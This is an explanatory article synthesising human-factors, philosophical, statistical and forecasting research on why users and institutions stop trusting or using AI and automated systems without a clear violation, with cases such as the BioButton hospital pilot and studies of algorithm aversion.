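# How users and institutions decide to stop trusting an AI without a clear violation

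## What it means to stop trusting a system that has broken no rule

People and organisations often stop using an AI system, or stop dealing with the company behind it, even though nobody can name a rule it broke or a person it harmed. For example, a hospital drops a monitoring tool, an office lets a subscription lapse, or a government department bars a supplier. Some of these decisions remove a system with a hidden defect before it does damage, while others discard a system that was working well, and the people who decided may never find out which they did. Human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), philosophy, statistics and law have each examined parts of the problem, using terms that overlap but don't quite match.

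### A year with the BioButton

In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, began attaching a small sensor called the BioButton to the chests of patients in its bone marrow transplant unit. The sensor tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, and software checks the readings for signs that a patient is getting worse. Its maker, BioIntelliSense (2023), announced a "transformational program" and described the device as cleared by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

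The nurses were less sure. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at the hospital, calls the alerts "vague" in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. They flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and she often followed up on alarms and found no problem. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond, but Beebe says managers had few clear answers. The nurses heard that the device could help catch bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that such a stroke changes heart rate, temperature and breathing only after it causes slurred speech or difficulty waking, which the sensor doesn't measure.

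The hospital stopped using the alerts after a pilot of about a year. It said they offered no clear advantage over the monitors it already had. The article reports no missed emergencies or injured patients.

Houston Methodist, in Texas, made the opposite decision about the same device. KFF Health News describes nurses there monitoring the readings remotely from a round-the-clock control room. Hospital officials told Advisory Board (2024) that patients were doing better and nurses had less work. That is a customer's impression, not a controlled comparison, but it need not conflict with the verdict in California. A sensor may help a lot on a ward where staff look in occasionally and very little in a transplant unit full of attentive nurses.

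### Trust, reliance and the fit between them

Trust is a person's or organisation's expectation that a system will serve their goals where they cannot fully check it. This definition is close to the one in Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as an attitude that people hold under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it.

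Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because turning it on takes more effort than it saves. So when a hospital stops using a tool, its reliance has ended, but it may or may not have stopped trusting the tool first. The UC Davis statement is about reliance, while Beebe's complaints are about trust.

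A system's trustworthiness is how well it performs and behaves, regardless of how much anyone trusts it. Lee and See group the information people have about it into performance (what the system does, including its record), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). They add that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A buyer who knows only that a tool has run for a year without trouble is relying on performance alone.

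Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Suppose 60% of a monitor's alarms are correct. A nurse who expects about 60% has calibrated trust, one who expects 90% trusts too much, and one who expects 20% trusts too little. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. If a new version gets 90% of its alarms right and the first nurse's expectation rises only from 60% to 63%, that nurse's trust was calibrated at first but has poor resolution.

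Trust can be specific to a function or to a period of time. With high functional specificity, a nurse accepts a patient monitor's heart-rate readings but doubts its stroke warnings. With high temporal specificity, the nurse's trust drops when a sensor works loose and recovers once someone refits it, instead of following the monitor's long-run average performance. Low functional specificity makes withdrawing trust clumsy, because someone who cannot tell which function is weak can only keep or reject the whole system.

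Adjusting trust to a system's real abilities requires knowing how capable the system is. Experimenters know because they set the error rate or at least state it, but a hospital deciding whether to keep a sensor has no such figure. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on this kind of adjustment and found laboratory and online experiments but no field studies.

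### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what can go right and wrong with automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). It defines *use* as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, which includes sensible refusals. For example, UC Davis told reporters that its protocol recommends taking blood after an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but that nurses may decide otherwise (*Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review).

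*Misuse* is relying on a system to do more than it can. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

*Disuse* is rejecting or underusing a system that would have helped. Lee and See note that some operators in paper mills refused automated controllers, which undermined the gains the equipment could have brought. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say these occur when whoever sets the alarm threshold forgets how rare the dangerous condition is. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of the medical literature, reports that hospitals, too, sometimes abandon technically sound tools, and that trust erodes when clinicians cannot understand how a model reached its conclusion. Disuse is closely related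 to algorithm aversion, which is choosing a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people around it. Scientific American describes the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada whose hospital's AI flagged an elderly patient for sepsis. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, but the nurse in charge cited the alert and told him to go ahead. He refused, and a doctor chose another treatment. The alert may have been accurate, but the working practice was at fault because it turned the alert into an order. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, describes a less visible form of abuse, in which a tool shifts work from doctors to nurses and nobody acknowledges it.

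UC Davis's decision to drop the alerts was good use if they added nothing, but disuse if they would have caught a deteriorating patient whom the nurses missed. The hospital ran the sensor alongside its existing monitors, which is a sensible way to find out, and this suggests the decision was good use. But judging a decision to be misuse or disuse requires knowing how trustworthy the system is, and a team that is still deciding does not know that.

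### What counts as a clear violation

A clear violation is an identified act or output that breaks a rule, a contract term or a stated specification, or that causes demonstrated harm. A monitor that showed a normal heartbeat during a cardiac arrest would be one. Vague alerts are not violations unless somebody had specified how precise they must be. Hart's case is not one either, since no harm followed and nobody has shown that the alert was wrong. A sepsis model from the records company Epic comes closer to a violation. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than marketed, while Epic points to studies in which it improved outcomes. Whether the reported shortfall counts as a violation depends on whether the marketing amounted to a specification.

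Much of what actually unsettles people falls short of this standard:

- **Unexplained change.** A system's outputs shift after an update, or its surroundings change, and nobody can say what that did to its accuracy. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, cites a test of 128 pairings of models and datasets in which performance decayed over time in 91%. The review warns against reading that figure as a forecast for pathology tools.
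- **Missing assurance.** Somebody asks a reasonable question about the system and gets no good answer, as when the UC Davis nurses asked about body types.
- **Distrust of the maker.** The doubt concerns the company's honesty, competence or loyalties, and the product has done nothing unusual.
- **A hunch.** An experienced user feels that something is off and cannot say what.

Missing assurance is often undercutting evidence, which suggests that the grounds for trust are weak but not that the system did anything wrong. If a buyer learns that a vendor tested its tool only on easy cases, the good test results become weak support for trusting the tool, but they don't become evidence that it fails.

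### Degrees of withdrawal

Withdrawal is any step that ends or reduces reliance. Lee and See treat reliance as on or off for simplicity, but say that in practice it is often graded. The smallest withdrawal is a single override, such as when a nurse disregards one alert. A hospital can also add checks by having a second person or instrument confirm the tool's output, or narrow the tool's job, for example by keeping the heart-rate trend but switching off the stroke warning. Suspension takes the system out of service until somebody answers a question about it, with the intention of restoring it if the answer is satisfactory. Retirement, or decommissioning, is intended to be permanent. Excluding the vendor is the broadest withdrawal because it also removes products that nobody had doubts about.

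Published guidance ties some of these steps to measurements. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories define one threshold for a warning and another for a stop. Crossing them should lead the laboratory to investigate, escalate, update the tool under supervision or, when safety is threatened, suspend it temporarily. After a change of scanner, stain or software, the laboratory should assess the effect and, where necessary, revalidate the tool before reactivating it. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* tells agencies to specify in advance what would trigger retraining or suspension, and to plan for a system's retirement, including how to transfer data and notify those affected.

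Thresholds help when something measurable has changed. A team that finds a tool's alerts vague may have no number to point to. It can still suspend the tool, but it should write down the question it wants answered. Otherwise nobody can say what result would justify bringing the tool back, and the suspension becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Distrust, and the habit of not asking

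Two organisations can take the same step and mean different things by it. According to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, you trust someone to do something when you believe she has committed to doing it and you rely on her to do it. You distrust her when you believe she has made that commitment but don't rely on her to keep it. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020) repeats Hawley's example. She does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them in this, because they never committed to doing it.

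A neutral state lies between trust and distrust, and D'Cruz shows how trust can lapse into it. Suppose you learn that someone who has been consistently reliable had no feasible option but to be reliable. You no longer have a basis for your good opinion of them, but you have no reason to think badly of them, and you may even keep relying on them.

Hawley's definition gives doubtful results in some borderline cases. D'Cruz imagines a nephew, newly qualified as a lawyer, who is fervently committed to representing you in a difficult case. You turn him down because he is inexperienced, and it is unclear whether that is distrust. A financier who bets that borrowers will default believes they have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to meet it, yet hardly seems to distrust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out a narrower, more widely accepted view that distrust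 is neither a mere lack of trust nor mere non-reliance, and that it carries a criticism its target would probably resent.

A sensor makes no commitments, but its maker may. However, Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, as Bennett (2023) records in *Trusting groups*. On her account, a hospital that distrusts a vendor is accusing it of being set to break its commitments, and should have grounds for the accusation. A hospital that has merely stopped trusting the vendor needs to show only that its earlier reasons for trust no longer hold. Distrust need not be an accusation of bad faith. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, counts among the untrustworthy the "terribly nice person" who promises too much and the person who overestimates his own skill. She also warns of trust that was never appropriate. If I count on a colleague to remind me of a meeting and she doesn't,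 the fault is mine. Similarly, a hospital would be at fault if it expected stroke detection from a device whose maker never offered it.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that requires no commitment from the trusted thing, so it can apply directly to objects. Trusting in this sense means relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. People walking on firm ground can think about other things, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes they test each step, relying on the ground without trusting it. This kind of trust ends when someone loses the general disposition not to question, which a passing question doesn't remove. Because dispositions come in degrees, the trust can fade gradually.

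On this view, adding checks to a system can end trust in it even while people continue to rely on it. Nguyen also rejects the idea that trust in a product is really trust in its designers. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether that particular rope will still hold after its history of use, and the manufacturer's goodwill does not settle this. The builders of machine-learning systems also do not always understand what they have built. A model can therefore be defective even if the company that made it is honest, or sound even if the company has a poor reputation.

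### How far a suspicion should move the odds

None of these distinctions tells a hospital how seriously to take a worry. Probability theory does so through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a defect after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the system is defective, divided by its probability if the system is sound. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help distinguish the two cases, however alarming it feels. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the system is sound.

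Suppose one in a hundred tools of a certain kind has a serious hidden defect, so the prior odds of a defect are 1 to 99. Staff then notice an unexplained change in the outputs of one of these tools. Such changes occur in 50% of defective tools and 5% of sound ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 10. The new odds are 10 to 99, so the probability of a defect is 10/109, or about 9%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such tools, 100 are defective and 9,900 are sound. The change appears in 50 of the defective tools and 495 of the sound ones, so a hospital that retired every tool with an unexplained change would discard about ten sound tools for each defective one. Most of the staff's suspicions would be wrong because defects are rare, which is the same reason Parasuraman and Riley found for false alarms.

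A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 100 to 99, slightly better than even, if it were independent of the first. Reports from two nurses are not independent if both noticed the same odd output or if they had talked to each other. The starting odds matter just as much. If the hospital learned that its figure of one in a hundred came from a vendor's brochure and that one in ten was more realistic, a single observation would put the probability of a defect at about 53%.

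## How trust rises and falls in people who operate automation

People who operate machines adjust their trust according to what they see the machine do, and rarely calculate odds. Psychologists have tracked this trust since the late 1980s in simulated factories, cars and control rooms. In most of these experiments the experimenter planted the faults, so they are most informative about visible failure. In a few, trust also fell while the machine's output stayed fine.

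### The loop between trust and use

Operators adjust their trust in automation as they watch it perform. Their trust then influences whether they leave it on, which determines what they can observe next. Lee and See call this a closed loop and point out that it can magnify small differences in initial trust. For example, an operator who starts out slightly trusting switches a controller on, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly more doubtful colleague runs the plant by hand and never sees the evidence that would change her mind.

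How much an operator can learn about automation she has stopped using depends on its type. If software highlights possible targets on a screen, she can ignore the highlights and still compare them with her own judgement. But a controller that runs a pump shows her nothing about its performance while it is off. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust doesn't fully recover when a faulty controller becomes reliable again.

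People who distrust automation watch it more closely as long as it stays on. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators monitored untrusted controllers more often than trusted ones. Because operators check trusted automation less often, their trust in it can keep growing despite occasional faults that they don't notice.

Psychologists disagree about whether checking a reliable system less often is a mistake. In experiments that Lee and See review, people with several tasks to do missed failures of a highly reliable system, while people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same multitasking result with experienced pilots and, in a separate experiment, with infrequent faults. Many researchers call this complacency. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 literature review for the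 European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that checking a reliable system less often is rational, and that even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some faults. For example, someone who checks a gauge every ten minutes will miss four in five of the faults that last two minutes. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove that the operator trusted the system too much. To show that, a researcher would have to compare how often the operator checked with how often the risk justified checking.

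### Experiments in a simulated dairy

Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in Moray's group in Toronto, began the experimental work on trust in automation. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two experiments on a simulated process plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. They used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence significantly lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

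Muir and Moray also tested how far distrust spreads. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, when a pump had a poor display, operators also lost trust in its control system, although the control system was competent. They still trusted similar but independent equipment. Operators can thus confine their distrust to one component, but they have more trouble separating the functions within it. The review warns that this leads them to override good decisions.

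The entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* in FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, in 2021, and classes it as failed. The new participants' overall trust followed the plant's dependability most closely, rather than their faith in it, and they used the automatic controls more than Muir and Moray's operators had. These differences concern what trust consists of and how often people use automation, so they do not undo the finding that faults lower trust, which many other experiments support.

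John Lee and Moray built on this work with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. One fault lasted a single trial, and the other persisted through a day's trials. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault.

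Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, see a weakness in the instructions. The experimenters told participants that they would assess the plant's performance, and listed trust as one of the criteria. This may have encouraged participants to rate trust as another measure of output.

### Lee and Moray's trust equation

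Lee and Moray summarised the ratings in an equation for trust on trial *t*:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

- **φ₁ Trust(t−1)** is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over.
- **A₁ Performance(t)** is the effect of how well the plant ran on this trial, and **A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1)** is the remaining direct effect of how well it ran on the last one.
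- **A₂ Fault(t)** is the effect of a fault on this trial. Fault is 1 if there was one and 0 if there wasn't, and A₂ is negative. **A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1)** is the direct effect of a fault on the previous trial.
- **a(t)** is random variation.

The following run uses invented coefficients, chosen only to show how the equation behaves. Let φ₁ be 0.6, A₁ 0.03, φ₂ 0.2, A₂ −1 and φ₃ 0.2, with performance as a percentage of the production target and no random variation. With performance at 100% and no faults, trust settles at 9. A fault then cuts performance to 80%:

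Trust = 0.6 × 9 + 0.03 × 80 + 0.006 × 100 − 1 = 7.4

If an engineer repairs the pump before the next trial, performance returns to 100%, but the fault still has an effect:

Trust = 0.6 × 7.4 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.006 × 80 − 0.2 = 7.7

| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
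| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 |

Trust falls 1.6 points in one trial and is still 0.3 points below its old level after four trials without a fault. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling towards 4.2. Real operators differ from both columns. After a repair, their trust may not fully recover if they have switched to manual control. Lee and See report that when a fault persists, trust declines only until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

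The equation gives little weight to a long record. An operator who has seen 20 perfect trials and one who has seen 200 both have a trust level of about 9, and the same fault lowers both to 7.4. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* makes the stronger claim that, in Lee's model, only the one or two most recent experiences matter.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, use ordinary memory to explain why recent events have more influence on trust. In their model, a person stores each encounter as a situation, a choice and an outcome, then predicts the next outcome by blending similar memories. Memories strengthen with repetition and fade with time. The researchers compared the model with people who chose between an instant automatic search cue that was right 70% of the time and a perfect cue that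 came five seconds later. The model's estimate of the automatic cue's reliability was close to people's own ratings.

The two accounts differ in how much old experiences matter. In the invented run above, a failure 100 trials ago has no measurable effect, but in the memory model, with a decay parameter of 0.5, it still contributes a tenth as much to a memory's strength as a failure one trial ago. The memory model therefore makes it easier to understand why someone might hold an old failure against a system that has worked well ever since.

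Lee and Moray's equation also has no term for rumours, unanswered questions or doubts about the manufacturer. An operator who followed it would never lose trust in a machine that kept performing, but real operators do. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small, unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large, consistent one. They add that unexpected behaviour can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. This gives some experimental support to people who are uneasy about an unexplained change, but it shows only that such changes lower trust, not that they indicate a defect.

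### Why one failure outweighs one success

Yang and colleagues measured how much people's trust in an automated aid changed from one trial to the next. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them, in each of 40 trials, which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants chose, received the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

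A correct recommendation raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. About three successes made up for one failure. Part of this asymmetry may be good reasoning rather than bias. Suppose an aid is either 90% or 70% reliable. A failure is three times as likely from the worse aid (30% against 10%), while a success is only about 1.3 times as likely from the better one (90% against 70%). By that arithmetic, one failure should cancel more than four successes.

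Other differences are harder to justify. When participants had first chosen correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer but by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one, even though the aid had made the same error. People who judge this way will be too lenient towards a system whose mistakes their colleagues keep catching. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first chosen wrongly but by 1.2 when the participant was already right, so an expert who seldom needs help will be slow to trust a good aid.

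### Trust against self-confidence

Whether people use automation depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the automation. Lee and Moray's 1994 study found that operators use an automatic controller when they trust it more than their own ability to do the task, and switch to manual control when their self-confidence is higher. For example, an operator who rates her trust in the controller at 7 and her confidence in herself at 6 leaves it on. If a month of practice raises her self-confidence to 8, she turns it off, even though neither the controller nor her trust in it has changed.

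In Lee's dissertation, a model that combined operators' trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment reproduced the pattern with different faults. The individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so the model succeeded partly because it included some operators' tendency to prefer manual control.

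Lee and See report that errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment they describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that reproduced their own performance exactly, although refusing the system gained them nothing.

According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, system faults and false diagnoses reduce operators' trust in the system, while accidents they experience reduce their self-confidence. Yang and colleagues doubt that trust and self-confidence are so separate, since participants' own ability affected how much credit they gave the aid. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a master's thesis with data from 340 participants, models the decision to rely on automation as an effect of the two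 combined. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* notes a small body of research in which the combination of trust and self-confidence affected people's decisions to switch automation on, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. If that holds generally, an organisation cannot infer from falling use that a tool has got worse.

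### False alarms and misses

Warning systems make two kinds of errors. A false alarm is an alert without a cause, and a miss is the lack of an alert when there should have been one. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* adds the nuisance alert, which is technically correct but useless because someone has already dealt with the problem.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to warning systems. Compliance means acting when a warning sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower use, means taking no action while the system indicates that all is well. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to keep checking when no warning sounds.

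Two imaginary patient monitors show why the difference matters. Each runs for 1,000 hours, and an emergency occurs in 10 of them. Monitor A sounds in all 10 and in 90 other hours. Monitor B sounds in only 6 of the 10 and gives no false alarms. A nurse can relax while A is silent, but nine out of ten of its alarms are false. With B, the nurse should run to every alarm and still check on patients when it is silent. Although B is correct in 99.6% of hours and A in only 91%, B misses four emergencies and A misses none.

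In experiments, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*) found that false alarms lowered drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. Lebiere and colleagues cite a study of anaesthesia in which staff ignored many alarms they believed were false. Ignoring an alarm was sometimes the right response, but the habit can carry over to a real emergency, and some operators come to reject the alarm system entirely. Each alarm takes work to answer, so when most are false, switching the system off saves effort every day and rarely does visible harm. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's reactions, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect.

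Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and estimated that people are better off without an aid when its reliability is below about 70%. Yang and colleagues, who used this figure to choose their own reliability levels, explain that aids above the threshold improve task performance, while aids below it may harm performance.

The figure is an average, so a hospital shouldn't use it as a pass mark. Always following an aid that is right 70% of the time hurts someone who would be right 85% of the time alone, but helps someone who would be right 55% of the time. A single reliability figure also leaves out the balance between false alarms and misses, as the two monitors show. The average also differs from the reliability below which trust drops quickly. Lee and See found estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for that level, and concluded that no single level applies everywhere.

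### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

People tolerate errors better when they can predict them. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports that air traffic controllers came to accept a conflict alert with known reliability problems because they understood its limits and saw its benefits. The review also describes experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which university students used an automated aid for identifying targets in combat. Students who knew when the aid was likely to err did better. Lee and See report that, in later work by the same group, people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when it proved imperfect.

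It makes sense that knowing when an aid is likely to fail protects an operator's trust in it. If the operator knows that the aid misreads images in fog, a mistake in fog is not evidence of how it performs on a clear day. The operator can overrule it in fog and keep using it otherwise. An operator who doesn't know about the problem has to treat the same mistake as evidence against the whole system.

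An explanation can raise trust without being correct. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review, cites work in which the quality of explanations changed people's reliance independently of how well the model performed. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received more information about a model became less able to detect and correct its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in. A vendor's explanation is therefore most useful when it predicts where errors will occur, because the customer can then check the prediction.

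### Language models and agents

There is little direct evidence about newer AI. Fike and colleagues examined six studies of AI decision support, some of them about ChatGPT, and only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and tracked the response. In that experiment (Klingbeil and colleagues, 2024), trust fell modestly and reliance fell even less. Fike and colleagues call this persistent overreliance, but note that none of the six studies formally compared people's trust with the system's actual performance over time.

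The self-confidence rule offers one explanation. If errors lower someone's trust in a chatbot from 8 to 6 but their confidence in doing the task alone is 5, they will keep using it. Another is that people treat a conversational system more like a colleague. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) found a weaker link between trust and delegation in simulated plants when participants believed their partner was human. None of these studies tested either explanation on language models.

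Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that the older research applies only partly to chatbots, because it studied systems that do bounded tasks with measurable results. Chatbots answer open-ended requests, and some keep a memory of the user, so their behaviour changes with use. Companies also update models without telling users. Each of these differences makes Lee and Moray's equation harder to apply. The carried-over term, Trust(t−1), makes sense only if the user is still dealing with the system that earned that trust, which may not be the case after an unannounced update.

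People may judge an agent, which carries out tasks on its own, by how it works as well as by its results. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a screen for odd circles alongside software agents. Some agents swept the screen row by row. Others went straight to each target, which worked very well but looked like random wandering. In an earlier analysis of the task, the researchers found that people gave higher trust ratings to more capable agents and to agents whose strategy was easier to follow. An update that made an agent more effective but harder to follow could therefore make people trust it somewhat less.

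Performance(t) is the hardest term to apply to AI. In the dairy, participants learned after every trial how well the plant had run. Someone who asks a chatbot for a legal summary sees a fluent answer and may never learn that it was wrong, so the error raises trust as a correct answer would. If a colleague later finds one mistake, the user has reason to doubt every earlier answer that nobody checked. The equation cannot represent this loss of trust because it includes past performance only as it appeared at the time.

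## Why people drop an algorithm that does better than they do

Operators tend to switch automation off when they trust themselves more than the machine, even if the machine is better. Forecasting experiments show this most clearly, because researchers can compare every forecast with what happened. In this research, "algorithm" means any forecasting formula based on evidence, and the ones studied are mostly simple statistical models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies in which such formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average. The paper introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's habit of choosing the human forecaster anyway.

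### Betting on the model or on yourself

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They read real MBA students' application details, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each student's class percentile on a measure of success that combined grades, reputation among classmates and later career. A statistical model predicted the same measure from the same details.

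The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, the second made their own forecasts and saw the results, the third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for ten more students, and earned $1 for each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

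Most people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, while most who had seen it bet on the human. The published test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both forecasters than among those who had not seen the model. The gap was about 24 points when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. It was only 13 to 16 points in two online experiments, where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and the model's advantage was much larger.

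Seeing the human make mistakes had no such effect. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters across the five experiments, 610 saw the model do better than the human. Even these people bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment the difference could be due to chance.

Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost people money. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own, so those who bet on themselves gave up more than a fifth of the bonus. In the larger airline experiment, they would have earned 49 cents using the model's forecasts and 30 cents using their own.

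None of this involved a clear violation. The model made ordinary forecasting errors, which nobody had promised it would avoid, and people switched to a less accurate forecaster.

### Perfect machines and machines that cannot learn

Dietvorst and colleagues asked people how likely the human and the model each were to make an exactly right forecast, and in every group they asked, people gave the model the better chance. This is evidence against an old explanation for why people drop algorithms, which is that they want perfect forecasts and think only a human can provide them.

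People did expect too much of the model, but they overestimated themselves by a larger factor. Participants in the airline study who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. High expectations alone therefore do not explain why only the model lost support. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed that people accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* That is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, because those participants thought the model had the better chance of an exact answer and still bet against it.

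Another explanation is that people believe humans learn from mistakes and algorithms don't. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told 200 people about either a psychologist or an algorithm whose personality assessments had been correct 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, people rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (5.0 against 4.6), and the difference in perceived ability to learn statistically accounted for part of that gap.

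The researchers then showed some people a record that improved over time, with 60% correct in the first three months, 70% in the first six months and 80% in the first year. Trust in the algorithm was 5.0 when people saw this record and 4.5 when they saw only the 80% figure. Trust in the psychologist was the same in both cases.

These results support the learning explanation, but the two records may not be equivalent. If the percentages are running totals and the workload was steady, 70% after six months and 80% after twelve means that 90% of the assessments in the second half of the year were correct. People who trusted the improving algorithm more may have worked out that it was now better than 80%. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same record didn't increase trust in the psychologist.

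### Matters of taste and a little control

People are also more reluctant to use algorithms for tasks they see as subjective, as Castelo and colleagues reported in 2019. Reich and colleagues repeated the comparison, asking participants to place their trust on a scale from 0 (the human expert) to 100 (the algorithm), with 50 for no preference. The average was 34 for recommending a treatment for a disease, which the researchers classed as objective, and 26 for predicting personality traits. People favoured the human in both cases, so subjectivity strengthened an existing preference. Subjectivity also does not explain the airline experiments well, because the forecasts in them had a factual answer.

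Lack of control matters more in practice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

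A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

About as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though a change of 2 hardly matters when the model is off by 17.5. In a third experiment, more than 80% of people still chose to use the model in some form after they had made ten forecasts and learned how large their errors were.

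People also want control over forecasts that come from other people. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a model's forecasts and others another person's, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles. Letting people adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted the other person's from 21% to 41%. With or without this option, people turned down the human adviser more often than the model, so some of what looks like aversion to algorithms may be a preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's.

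In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest overall effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. They suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms.

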